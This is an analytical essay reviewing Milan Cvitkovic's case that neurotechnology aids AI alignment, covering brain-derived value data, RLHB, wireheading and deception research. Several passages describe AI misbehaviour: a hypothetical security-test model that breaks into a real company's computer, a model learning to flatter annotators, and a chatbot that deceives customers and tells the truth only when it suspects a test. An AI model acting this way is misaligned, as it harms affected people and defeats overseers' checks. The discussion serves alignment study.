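# Milan Cvitkovic's argument that neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment

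## Milan Cvitkovic and the argument in outline

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Most alignment research concerns how to train AI systems, how to test them, and which internal computations produce their behavior. Milan Cvitkovic, who founded a company in neurotechnology (tools that measure or influence the nervous system), argues that researchers should also work on the human side of the problem. He reasons that people's values come from their brains and that the instruments for observing brains are still crude, so better instruments would help make AI systems safe.

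Cvitkovic works in neurotechnology, so he has a professional interest in the conclusion. *The Transformative Power of Neurotechnology*, Protocol Labs' write-up of one of his talks, describes him as the founder and CEO of Integral Neurotechnologies, and the Foresight Institute's page *Milan Cvitkovic* lists him as a cofounder. His interest does not weaken the argument, but it is a reason to examine closely his account of what neuroscience lacks.

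### Three texts

He has made the case in three places, for different readers and with different degrees of confidence.

The longest version is *Cause Area* (2022), a report Cvitkovic wrote with the help of three research assistants. He posted it to the EA Forum, a discussion board for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The forum's *Neurotechnology* page dates the post to 10 August 2022. Cvitkovic wanted to persuade philanthropists to fund what he calls differential neurotechnology development, which means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing neurotechnologies before the others. He lists five possible benefits, starting with the treatment of brain disorders and including help with safe AI. He also lists greater risk from AI as a possible harm.

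Cvitkovic entered a shorter version in a contest that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran to find new causes to support. In *Cause Exploration Prizes*, Smith counted more than 150 good-faith submissions and gave Cvitkovic's entry one of twenty honorable mentions, worth $500. Smith added that a prize did not imply agreement with an entry's claims.

Cvitkovic gave the talk the same year at LabWeek22 in Lisbon, in a series called Breakthroughs in Computing, to an audience he expected to know more about software and cryptocurrency than about brains. He compared neurotechnology to the web in 1990, when the people building it were sure it was important but could not name one use that would justify the whole effort. So he went through many uses: curing disease, controlling sleep and mood, strengthening memory, correcting biased reasoning and, near the end, AI safety.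 He called neurotechnology "tied for the most important thing" that civilization should be working on, and said that the medical uses alone would make it a priority. Because the ranking rests on all the uses together, it does not show how much he thinks neurotechnology can do for alignment.

The essay *Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment* (2023) is entirely about alignment. Cvitkovic set out his case in numbered propositions with numbered reasons. He published the essay on his own website, which has no comments section, and asked for feedback through a link post on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. The link post drew two long comments. *Cause Area* had drawn seven comments, some of them Cvitkovic's own replies, so neither text has had much public scrutiny on the forums where he posted them.

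### What counts as neurotechnology

In *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic defines a neurotechnology as any tool that "directly, exogenously observes or manipulates" the state of a nervous system ("exogenously" means from outside). Brain implants, MRI scanners, antidepressants and caffeine all qualify. Exercise, films and augmented-reality glasses do not, because they change the brain through the body's own channels. Cvitkovic allows that meditation and hypnosis could count, but leaves them aside.

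A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that passes signals between a nervous system and a computer, such as an implant that lets a paralyzed person move a cursor. Neuroimaging means measuring the brain's structure or activity, for example with magnetic resonance, ultrasound or light.

The alignment argument relies mostly on neuroimaging, a small part of a category that ranges from coffee to gene therapy. Evidence that one neurotechnology would help with AI safety is therefore weak evidence that the others would. Cvitkovic accepts this, writing that the variety of neurotechnologies limits the value of blanket speculation about their risks and benefits for AI safety, and that each needs its own assessment.

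### The premises

The Protocol Labs write-up of the talk has the argument in its most compact form. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Human values arise in brains.
2. Introspection and language reach only part of what goes on there, and thousands of years of both have not yielded a statement of values fit for aligning AI.
3. Better data from the brain could reach more of it.
4. Neuroscience is held back mainly by its tools.
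5. So better tools for observing and influencing the brain would help alignment.

Cvitkovic defended the starting point by telling the Lisbon audience that the brain is "empirically the ultimate arbiter of morality", and that anyone who disagrees should consider whether a brain had a part in forming that opinion. This establishes that brains produce moral judgments, but not that examining brains is a good way to learn what is right. Brains also produce judgments about prime numbers, and mathematicians do not examine brains to find out which numbers are prime.

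Alignment does not require finding moral truth, though. If the aim is for AI systems to pursue what people value, the relevant facts are about people, and the brain is a reasonable place to look for them. A different difficulty remains, which Cvitkovic himself raises in *Cause Area*. "Human values" may not be a well-defined concept, and they may belong to groups rather than to any single brain.

His point about language is historical. People have tried for a few thousand years to make their moral judgments explicit and usable, and he sees nothing in the results that looks particularly suitable for aligning AI. This seems fair as history, but those people failed at writing down a general account of their moral judgments. An AI system can learn from many particular judgments without one. Developers already train models this way with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses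 people's judgments of a model's outputs as the source of its rewards. So the long record of failed moral systems leaves open how much of what people value can be recovered from their words and choices.

Cvitkovic's case for brain data draws on the recent history of AI, in which large datasets have tended to drive progress. The argument is that an AI system has to learn values, so it should have more and better data about them, and a recording of the brain during a moral judgment might contain something that the spoken verdict leaves out. But the recording is useful only if someone can tell which part of the signal belongs to the judgment, and that requires far better neuroscience than exists today.

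The essay gives at least one other kind of reason, in which researchers use the brain to check their concepts rather than to extract values. As Joseph Emerson restates it in one of the two comments on LessWrong, researchers need a definition of a human cognitive operation to find out whether an AI model performs it, and the best way to validate the definition is to test it in humans. This reason does not depend on the claim that language has failed, but it requires good neuroscience, so the premise about tools still matters.

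### Are tools the bottleneck?

In the talk, Cvitkovic stated that premise only briefly, saying that neuroscience is "bottlenecked mainly by tools", and did not argue for it separately. His survey of existing instruments gives it some support, since none of those he listed captures the whole brain at the speed and scale of single neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. It follows events to the millisecond, but it blurs together activity across centimeters of tissue and picks up little from deep in the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but it detects changes in blood oxygen, which take half a second to a second and so lag far behind the electrical signals. Electrodes in the cortex can record individual neurons, but they require surgery and record only near where they are placed.

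He adds in *Cause Area* that most effort in neuroscience goes into exploring the brain with existing tools and little into building new ones. This is consistent with his premise, but it could also be because neuroscientists still have plenty to learn with the tools they have.

Others who want neuroscience to contribute to AI safety share his interest in neurotechnology. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a later technical roadmap, assesses seven ways neuroscience might help and calls for investment in neurotechnology. In The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, one writer names several abilities that matter for safety and that neuroscientists have characterized poorly, including balancing competing rewards and simulating other minds in order to cooperate. The writer concludes that progress on them will need large-scale neuroscience, which recent neurotechnology is making more feasible.

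The other commenter under the LessWrong link post had been urging the use of neuroscience in alignment since about 2010, but disagrees about what is missing. In this commenter's view, neurotechnology supplies experiments and data, but the essential ingredient is theory. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk, describes what such a theory could look like, based on the work of Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI. His theory divides the brain into two parts. One part learns from experience, much as a neural network does when training adjusts its initially random weights. The other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. If that is right, a central question for alignment is how the hardwired part keeps the learning part on course. Without the theory, even an experimenter with an excellent scanner would have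 no particular reason to ask that question.

Cvitkovic's proposals are fairly consistent with this. In *Cause Area*, he suggests that a funder pay for a workshop to plan experimental tests of some of Byrnes's hypotheses, and he wants AI safety researchers and neurotechnologists to design experiments around "existing and near-term neurotechnology". Here the theory came before the measurements, and some of the tests may not need new instruments.

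An EA Forum commenter argued that current imaging and stimulation methods had produced little of relevance to civilizational risks, and that the most valuable work would probably be computational, with no direct probing of the brain. Cvitkovic conceded much of the point about current methods, replying that he had included EEG, fMRI and existing stimulation devices for completeness and recommended none of them. But he maintained that while computational neuroscience will eventually be useful, how useful depends on how well people can measure and manipulate the brain.

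The reply is true, since a model of the brain can hardly be better than the data behind it, but this doesn't mean that data is what limits progress today. An example from the talk suggests the opposite. Researchers trained a generative AI model on fMRI recordings, showed a person a picture of a face, and reconstructed the picture from the person's brain activity alone. Cvitkovic offered it as a demonstration of how much even a slow signal can yield. The scanner was of a long-established type, and it was the generative model that let the researchers get so much out of it. Tools also depend on concepts. Cvitkovic said in the same talk that before anyone can measure subjective well-being in the brain, researchers will have to work out what it is at the neurological level.

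I think naming a single bottleneck would give one side of this exchange too much credit, and the conclusion does not need one. Better tools would help alignment if they sped up the relevant neuroscience, and neither commenter denies outright that they would. Whether tools are the main bottleneck matters when a funder has to choose between a new scanner and a group of theorists.

### Necessary, useful, or worth a place in the portfolio

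Cvitkovic's conclusion could be stated at three strengths. Neurotechnology could be necessary for alignment, it could be useful because it makes alignment more likely, or it could deserve a place in a portfolio, with some people and money going to it alongside other approaches. Being useful isn't enough to earn a place in the portfolio, because that also depends on cost and on what else the same resources could do. But the portfolio claim doesn't require confidence that neurotechnology will succeed, since a cheap project with a modest chance of success can be worth funding.

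In the talk, Cvitkovic qualified his argument for the portfolio. He said neurotechnology is "not a silver bullet by any means" and that none of its uses for AI safety is likely to matter within five years. He did not want anyone to cut back work on the safety of language models, on interpretability (the study of the computations behind a model's behavior) or on governance. He argued that civilization should not narrow its options so early.

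The title of the 2023 essay is much bolder. "Critical" ordinarily means indispensable, and Emerson took the argument in that sense, asking why Cvitkovic expects concepts derived from human cognition to be essential for alignment. The reason Emerson restates is more modest. It is that a definition is necessary and that tests in humans are the best way to validate it, so worse ways might still be good enough. This supports the claim that neurotechnology is useful for one part of alignment research, but it does not show that alignment would fail without it.

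The talk's premises also don't imply that neurotechnology is necessary for alignment. That conclusion would require the stronger claim that no amount of speech, writing and observed choice could give an AI system an adequate grasp of what people value. Cvitkovic's historical point about language is much weaker than that.

The portfolio claim has better support, and the best argument for it is a practical one from *Cause Area*. Neurotechnology draws on neurobiologists, biomedical engineers and medical device designers, few of whom would otherwise work on AI safety, so it mostly does not compete with other safety research for talent. It can still compete for money, because a philanthropist who pays for an ultrasound scanner out of a fixed AI safety budget has less left for other safety research.

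## Brain data as evidence about human values

Cvitkovic's first proposed use of neurotechnology for AI safety, in both *Cause Area* and the talk, is to collect better data about what people value. He suggests recording moral judgments and measuring wellbeing. *Cause Area* also proposes gathering enough data about particular people to model how each of them judges.

### Moral judgments as they form

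AI developers can currently find out what someone thinks is right only by asking or by watching what the person does. Cvitkovic suggests a neuroimaging device that could detect moral intuitions, doubts and judgments without the person expressing them. People might wear it through the day, along with smart glasses that record whatever they are reacting to. In the talk, according to Protocol Labs' write-up, he imagined using an implant for this, and contrasted stating a verdict on a hypothetical case with watching a judgment happen "in real time, in context".

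Using brain data would yield more evidence about human values, since nobody would have to stop and answer questions. Cvitkovic also expects better data, because neuroimaging might separate a moral judgment from other brain activity, such as motivated reasoning, in which people argue themselves into the conclusion that suits them. For example, a manager might decide that a colleague doesn't deserve a bonus when denying it increases the manager's own. If a scan could show that self-interest drove the decision, an AI developer could give that judgment less weight.

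Each recording would become a training example that pairs a situation with a person's judgment, perhaps with a measure of their confidence. A developer could use these examples to train a reward model, the component of RLHF that learns from people's ratings how to score an AI system's outputs.

To train a decoder to recognize motivated reasoning, however, researchers first need recordings of reasoning that they already know is motivated. They could try to create some by giving a random half of their participants a financial stake in the answer and comparing the two groups' brain activity. But this would only train the decoder to recognize the effect of having a stake, and a manager with a stake can still be right about the bonus.

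*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) is the attempt closest to Cvitkovic's idea. The researchers believed they were the first to use scans of moral reasoning to make language models more brain-like. They used fMRI recordings of people who considered scenarios describing moral, immoral and neutral actions and then rated each action from 1 to 4. Every scan therefore came with a scenario chosen by an experimenter and the participant's rating, both of which would be missing for unspoken judgments in daily life.

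### What 90% accuracy would show

*Cause Area* lists questions that Cvitkovic wants forecasters to address, including when neuroimaging will predict a user's moral judgments in advance, in a binary task, with more than 90% accuracy. That accuracy would be more impressive if the judgments were hard to predict without neuroimaging.

Suppose Ana judges 100 actions as either acceptable or wrong. Given a description of each action and a record of her past opinions, a language model correctly predicts 85 of her verdicts. With brain scans added, it predicts 90, just short of the threshold. That is a real gain, since it removes a third of the errors, but most of the model's accuracy comes from the descriptions and past opinions. And if Ana condemns 91 of the 100 actions, a program that always predicts "wrong" would pass the test without any data.

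How far in advance the prediction comes also matters. A scan from the last second before Ana presses a button may pick up a decision she has already made. Such a scan would be valuable to someone who cannot press buttons, but an AI developer could wait a second and read Ana's answer.

The bigger problem is that the test measures predictions against what Ana says, so any disagreement between the scan and her statement counts as an error. If the scan picked up a conviction she was too embarrassed to voice, its score would go down. Success on this test therefore cannot show that scans reveal people's values more accurately than their words do.

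A better test would look at the disagreements. Suppose there are ten, and the experimenters ask Ana about all 100 actions again a month later, after she has heard arguments on both sides. If she changes her mind in six of the ten disputed cases but only five of the other 90, the scans probably held information that her first answers lacked. The experimenters should also ask her at the start how sure she is of each answer, because people tend to revise answers they were unsure of, and a confidence rating is much cheaper than a scan.

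### Wellbeing as part of an AI's objective

Cvitkovic argues for measuring wellbeing because people remember and predict their own wellbeing poorly, and often fail to do what would improve it. If neuroimaging could track how good or bad people feel from moment to moment, that measurement could be one part of what an AI system tries to maximize.

Using brain data as evidence about human values requires a neural measure that works, and it is hard to check one without relying on what people report. Researchers could compare the brain signal with what people say they feel at that moment. A signal that passed this check could be more accurate than people's later memories of how they felt, but it would be much harder to show that it was more accurate than the momentary reports used to validate it.

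Even an accurate measure of wellbeing could be a dangerous objective for an AI system. A system that maximized measured wellbeing might conclude that drugs or electrodes were the easiest way to do it. This would be wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's pleasure or motivation systems directly instead of achieving what normally activates them. The people affected might feel wonderful, so the measurement would be accurate, but they might have refused the treatment if asked beforehand.

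Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once it becomes a target. A brain signal might track wellbeing closely in ordinary life, but an AI system trying to raise the signal could find ways to do so without making anyone feel better, the simplest being to tamper with the sensor.

Cvitkovic acknowledges both dangers and writes that developers would have to take care to avoid them, but he doesn't say how. One option is to keep the measurement out of the training objective and use it only as a check. A developer could, for instance, compare the wellbeing of people who use two versions of an AI system. This gives up some of what Cvitkovic hoped for, but it puts much less optimization pressure on the measure. It also avoids treating wellbeing as the only thing people value, since many people would accept some unhappiness to keep a promise or learn the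 truth.

### A parliament of models

Values may belong to groups of people, and Cvitkovic allows that a group's values might contradict those of some of its members. For this case, he suggests using brain data to train models of many individuals, each of which reproduces one person's value judgments. He describes such a model as a partial whole-brain emulation. (A full emulation would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person does.) Enough of these models could then act as a "moral parliament" that an advanced AI system consults, since real people would presumably be too slow.

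For this to work, Cvitkovic says, the models' errors in predicting individuals would need to be much smaller than the differences between people. Suppose Ana and Ben give the same answer to 80 of 100 moral questions, so Ben's answers predict Ana's with 80% accuracy. A model of Ana that is 78% accurate would be a worse stand-in for her than Ben, and a parliament of such models would not represent its members' differences. A model that is 95% accurate would capture something particular to Ana.

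Brain data varies a lot between people, so modeling each individual takes a lot of scanning. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that training speech models further on fMRI recordings cut the amount of scanning needed from each new participant by a factor of five. The study measured how well the models matched brain responses to language, and the same reduction may not be possible for moral judgment.

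Even with accurate models, someone would still have to decide whom to include in the parliament and how to count the votes. An advanced AI system would also raise questions that the people being modeled had never considered, and a model's accuracy on familiar questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on these. Finally, a model that predicts only a person's first verdict cannot represent that person changing their mind, as members of a real parliament can when others persuade them.

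### Reinforcement learning from the human brain

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) offers a more concrete proposal for using brain data in training. It describes "reinforcement learning from human brain" (RLHB), an extension of RLHF in which annotators' brain activity supplements their ratings. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso works at a neurotechnology company, Ouroboros Neurotechnologies.

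The signals would come mainly from brain regions that neuroscientists associate with valuation. The ventral striatum responds to expected reward. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks how much a person values an option and how confident they are, and the neighboring orbitofrontal cortex tracks the size of rewards and willingness to pay. Donoso would also record the amygdala and the insula, which are involved in emotional salience and bodily feeling, respectively. Recording all of these together requires fMRI, with annotators lying still in a scanner. EEG would add little to the cost of an ordinary rating session but would be less comprehensive.

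Donoso offers one possible formula for the quantity that training would maximize:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) + \alpha B(x,y) \,\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's output. The first term, $r$, is the ordinary reward model, trained on people's ratings. The last term, also standard in RLHF, penalizes the model $\pi$ in proportion to how far it has drifted from a reference version of itself, $\pi_0$. The new term is $B$, a single number derived from valuation signals in the brain, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Since nobody can scan a person's reaction to every output during training, a second model would usually have to predict $B$ from earlier recordings.

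The choice of $\alpha$ can change which answer the formula ranks higher. Suppose the reward model scores answer 1 at 0.8 and answer 2 at 0.6, while the brain signal is 0.1 for answer 1 and 0.5 for answer 2. Ignoring the penalty, the answers tie when $\alpha$ is 0.5. Below that, answer 1 ranks higher, in line with the stated preference, and above it answer 2 does, in line with the brain's reaction. Brain data cannot settle what $\alpha$ should be, because choosing it means deciding how much weight to give a reaction relative to a considered judgment. With a large $\alpha$, the model might also learn to flatter people if flattery activates the ventral striatum.

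Donoso mentions other uses for the signals, such as letting confidence determine how much weight each rating gets. This looks safer than rewarding the model for producing a pleasant reaction, because the rating still determines which answer is better.

### Experiments with brain signals

Donoso cites one experiment as possible early evidence. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten people over 130 trials each. In each trial, participants read a prompt, saw an image that an AI model had generated from it, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted the answer with 80.7% accuracy from two seconds of EEG ending 0.3 seconds before the button press.

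The researchers then used the decoder to control image generation. When the decoder indicated dissatisfaction, a language model critiqued the image and rewrote the prompt, and the image generator tried again. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92% at the end. The experiment did not test RLHB, because it did not change any model's weights.

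The comparison was also only with the first image. If a generator satisfies people 65% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed about 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a hard prompt tends to fail repeatedly, but the calculation shows how much of the gain could come from trying again. Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady improvement over five rounds shows that the EEG feedback guided the process. But repeated critiques and rewrites could produce steady improvement by themselves, and running the same number of rounds without EEG would test this.

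They also had participants rate each image twice and dropped the trials with inconsistent answers. This gave the decoder cleaner labels, but it removed cases where people were unsure, when brain signals would have the best chance of adding to what they said. The experiment makes more sense given its main purpose, which was to help people who cannot easily speak or move by recovering the answers they would have given.

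Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain in 25 people as they watched or controlled a simulated robot and two video games. They used decoders to classify how well the robot or game character was performing from these recordings. The average F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, was 67% with two levels of performance and 46% with three. Decoders transferred poorly from one person to another, but a small amount of data from the new person raised the scores by 17% with two levels and 41% with three.

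In a follow-up paper, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to help a simulated robot learn to pick up a cube and put it in place. They added the brain signal at different points in the learning algorithm. It helped most when it adjusted the robot's estimates of how good each action was, and helped a little when it determined which past experiences the robot learned from. Adding it to the reward made almost no difference. The gains shrank when the researchers corrupted the decoder's output with noise, which suggests that the brain signal had caused them.

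Donoso's formula puts the brain signal in the reward. This result is only weak evidence against RLHB, since a robot arm learning one task is very different from a language model, and earlier experiments with EEG error signals reported faster learning. The more important limitation is that the decoder's labels came from how close the robot's actions were to optimal. As Santaniello and colleagues point out, these labels may not reflect what the participants thought. The researchers already knew which actions were optimal and were testing whether people's brain activity showed any trace of this.

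*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that language models became better at linguistic tasks when researchers increased how closely the models matched human brain activity. This supports the idea that models can learn something from brain recordings, but linguistic competence is not alignment. Donoso adopts a standard from earlier work that brain data is worth collecting when it is cheaper than behavioral data or reveals information that behavior cannot. None of these experiments shows that a brain signal reveals something about human values that behavior cannot.

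### Whether the brain contains values to find

Better instruments won't help if researchers don't know what they are looking for. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most did not define values. The papers relied heavily on preferences instead, often as choices between two options. The sampling probably exaggerates this somewhat, because the researchers collected papers that cited four influential works, at least three of which are about training AI on human preferences or feedback. But the finding still applies directly to brain data, because a decoder that learns from people pressing "satisfied" and "unsatisfied" buttons inherits whatever is wrong with treating those presses as a record of their values.

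Even with a good definition, values might not be a separate part of how the brain works. Someone who declines meat at a dinner party may care about animals, believe that meat is unhealthy, or want the host's approval. To tell these reasons apart, an experimenter has to find out what the person would do if the beliefs or the company changed. The valuation signals that Donoso wants to record have the same problem, because activity in the orbitofrontal cortex depends partly on a person's current state and can change with appetite while their principles stay the same.

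*Neuroscience and Alignment*, a forum post, argues for using neuroscience to work directly on AI systems' values rather than making the systems correctable or keeping them under control. In the discussion of the post, its author maintains that neuroscience turns value alignment into a technical problem. The author adds that an account of values only has to cover human brains and machine learning systems, not every possible mind, and reasons that an AI whose values corresponded to nothing in human values would certainly not be aligned.

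Narrowing the problem this way makes it easier and shows that this kind of alignment requires some correspondence between human and AI values. It does not show that such a correspondence exists, or that neuroscientists can isolate human values from beliefs, habits and moods.

With detailed enough brain data, researchers might find that people react more strongly to a neighbor's injury than to the same injury suffered by a stranger abroad. An AI developer would still have to decide whether the AI should care more about neighbors. Many people have the stronger reaction and also think they shouldn't act on it. Both the reaction and the disapproval are in the brain, but even a complete description of them would not determine which should prevail.

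One answer is to ask what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. AI safety researchers call this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and the LessWrong comment that calls for more theory in neuroscience is about it. The commenter once described CEV as "basically an exercise in applied neuroscience", and predicted around 2010 that a research community would use neuroscience findings to draft a set of human-friendly AI values before human-level AI arrived. The commenter says this became "a path not taken".

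One proposal that took its place was to simulate a group of wise people at high speed and let them work out the answer. More recent proposals rely on a powerful AI to discover the relevant structure of the human mind for itself. The commenter thinks both appeal to people who want a simple method that works in one shot. In the neglected alternative, human researchers would gradually work out the actual human decision procedure from data about brains and behavior. The commenter cites work by the philosopher June Ku on deriving an idealized, consistent set of goals from the conflicting imperatives in a real brain.

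The moral-judgment data in *Cause Area* would show only what people think now, even if it covered a million judgments. CEV requires a model of how those judgments would change with new information and more reflection. Neuroscience might eventually provide such a model, but someone would still have to decide which changes count as improvements. For example, a person can change their mind because of a good argument or because of exhaustion, and counting only the first as reflection is a judgment about how people ought to think.

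### Understanding values and acting on them

AI systems may already have enough information about human values. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about right and wrong, and they can usually predict what people would condemn. If the difficulty is getting them to act on that information, more data about values would not solve it.

In a hypothetical security test, an AI model has to break into a set of computers. The testers tell the model that everything it can reach is a simulation, but they have connected it to the internet by mistake. The model finds signs that one of the computers belongs to a real company, but discounts them and breaks in.

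It is hard to see what brain scans would add to the model's knowledge of values here, since people can easily put into words their objection to strangers breaking into their computers. The testers gave the model a false belief about its situation, so it is not simply knowingly doing wrong. But it fails in how it handles contrary evidence and how hard it presses on, and recordings of human moral judgments would not obviously correct either.

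Cvitkovic's best answer is that training shapes whether a model acts on what it knows. A model learns to act in ways that earned reward, and in RLHF the reward depends on what annotators notice and report. If they approve of finished tasks and overlook carelessness, they can train a model to be careless even though it could explain why carelessness is wrong. An annotator's brain might register unease about a reckless step even when the rating doesn't reflect that unease. Brain data could then improve the model's behavior without teaching it anything new about human values.

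That makes brain data relevant to the objection, but doesn't show that it is the best remedy. A developer could instead ask annotators to rate recklessness separately, which would cost far less than scanning them. And when a program checks whether a task has succeeded, there is no annotator whose unease could be recorded.

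## The human brain as a standard for testing and designing AI

Brain recordings could help with alignment even if they never revealed anyone's values. Researchers could use the recordings to check their understanding of a mental operation such as lying, then look for that operation inside an AI model. Cvitkovic's 2023 essay gives this argument as the second reason for its first proposition, and Emerson restates it. *Cause Area* and the talk contain the more ambitious idea of building AI systems that work more like brains.

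### From lying in people to lying in models

Emerson's restatement does not explain how such a test would work. The six steps below are a reconstruction, not Cvitkovic's procedure, and each can fail.

1. Define the operation. A first attempt might be that people lie when they assert something they believe is false, intending someone else to believe it. This could be wrong from the start, for example if an impulsive fib and a rehearsed cover story have little in common except the name.
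2. Get people to do it. If an experimenter tells participants to lie, they deceive nobody, and the recordings may show acting. Paying them for lies that succeed is more realistic, but the people who then choose to lie may differ in other ways from those who don't.
3. Record the brain and, if possible, perturb it. Lying can take effort and make people nervous, so a recording may pick up only the effort or the nerves. Disrupting the activity would be a better test. Ideally, the person would become worse at lying but no worse at an equally hard task that involves no deceit.
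4. Revise the definition. Brain data might show that one word covers two mechanisms. But when a recording doesn't fit the definition, the scan may simply be too coarse, and researchers who always blame the definition will end up describing their scanner.
5. Look for the counterpart in the model. A language model has no brain regions, so the definition has to describe a computation. For lying, this might be representing what is true, representing what the listener thinks, and choosing words that push the two apart. The model may still produce lies in some other way.
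6. Intervene. If researchers suppress the activity they have found and the model stops lying, the activity probably matters. If the lying continues, they may have the wrong mechanism, or the model may have a backup. The intervention could also damage abilities that people want, such as writing dialogue for a dishonest character.

AI models are much easier to study than brains. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues point out that AI researchers can read and edit every weight and activation in a model. Neuroscientists have noisy recordings of a small fraction of neurons and very limited ways to change what a circuit does. The procedure therefore relies on the brain, which is harder to study, to explain the model.

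Testing a definition on people is still useful because they supply agreed examples. An experimenter can ask participants what they believed and what they meant to do, whereas it is unclear whether a model has beliefs at all. But these advantages come mostly from talking to people and watching them. A psychologist can test a definition of lying that way without a scanner. Neurotechnology becomes important only when the definition includes a claim about mechanism.

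### Three false answers about a bank fee

Emerson is broadly sympathetic to the argument but doubts that researchers need human-derived definitions to prevent bad behavior. One alternative, from another paper, defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition refers to the listener's beliefs but doesn't require the model to have any. Researchers could then look for the internal operations that lead to the behavior and change them, without settling whether those operations match anything in people.

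Suppose a bank's chatbot tells customers that an account has no monthly fee, when the fee is $12. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- The chatbot represents the fee internally, predicts that customers who hear about it will leave, and denies it. Its training rewarded it for opening accounts.
- The chatbot is playing an enthusiastic salesman, as its instructions require, and produces what such a character would say. Asked in a neutral setting, it gives the correct fee.
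- The bank introduced the fee last week, and the chatbot's information is out of date.

The first two are versions of an example of Emerson's, and the third is an honest mistake. The definitions sort them differently:

| Definition | Against something like a belief | Playing a role | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserting what one believes is false, with intent to mislead | Yes | No | No |
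| Systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth | Yes | Yes, if it happens regularly and serves some end, such as sales | No, but it can look like deception |

The human-derived definition does not cover the role play, which misleads customers just as badly. Emerson adds that this kind of role play may have no counterpart in human cognition, in which case researchers would not find it by testing humans.

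The behavioral definition has more trouble with the honest mistake. Investigators could check whether the chatbot's errors tend to favor the bank, but if the bank only raises its fees, out-of-date information will always favor it. Asking about the fee in a neutral setting works better, because the role-playing chatbot will then get it right and the misinformed one will not.

A chatbot that deceives strategically is harder to catch. It might tell the truth whenever it suspects a test, so examining its outputs alone may not be enough. Emerson's alternative uses behavior to decide what counts as deception, then looks inside the model for the cause. Mineault and colleagues list this among the purposes of interpretability, which they hope can distinguish between a lack of knowledge, the parroting of incorrect information, and deception.

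Testing in humans might still help detect kinds of deception that nobody has yet seen in a model. A good general account of deception might help catch a new kind that a detector built from known cases could miss. But this works only if the new kind resembles human deception, which Emerson questions.

### Interpretability without brain recordings

Recent interpretability research has made progress without validation in the brain, so it is a fair test of whether such validation is necessary. Sparse autoencoders, for example, split a model's activity into features that people can often label. Researchers can then strengthen a feature and see what changes. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Anthropic's model Claude, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

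Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country where Mozart was born might represent "Austria" before it arrives at the euro. To find these steps, the lens averages Jacobians, which measure how small changes in one layer's activity affect what comes later, but some positions in a text contribute mostly noise to the average. The new version groups similar activity into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns to discard clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens, though they present the result as preliminary.

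Neuroscience did contribute to this field. Sparse autoencoders resemble earlier methods for analyzing neurons, and researchers studied image models by measuring how artificial neurons responded to lines of different curvature, much as others had done with neurons in monkeys. But these contributions were methods, and Mineault and colleagues think the field may already have absorbed many of the useful ones.

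The resulting tools are still not good enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand a model's mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult, to work that could help with safety within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

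Brain research probably would not fix this unreliability. If a monitor translates some of a model's activity as "planning to hide the error", it may have misread the model, or "hiding" may be a muddled concept. Research on humans could help only with the concept. To check for a misreading, researchers can alter the activity and see whether the model then reports its error.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had also given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems. Both decisions are discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain lying in the brain. If a complete account is this hard to get for an AI model, in which researchers can read and edit every number, it will probably take much longer for the brain, where they don't have that access.

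### Comparing answers to a moral question

In *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic suggests asking an AI system and a person the same complex moral question, then comparing the AI's computations with advanced neuroimaging data from the person. He notes that this would require "human interpretability", an understanding of how the person's neural computations produce their moral judgment. He expects the comparison to be easier if the AI imitates how the brain works.

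An ordinary language model has no units that correspond to particular neurons, but neuroscientists can still compare a model with a brain using representational similarity analysis. They present the same cases to both. For each pair of cases, they measure how similar the brain's two responses are to each other, and how similar the model's two responses are. Suppose the cases are breaking a promise to a friend, breaking a promise to a stranger, and stealing from a stranger. If the person's brain responds most similarly to the two broken promises, and the model responds most similarly to the two wrongs against strangers, the person may be sorting by the kind of wrong and the model by the victim.

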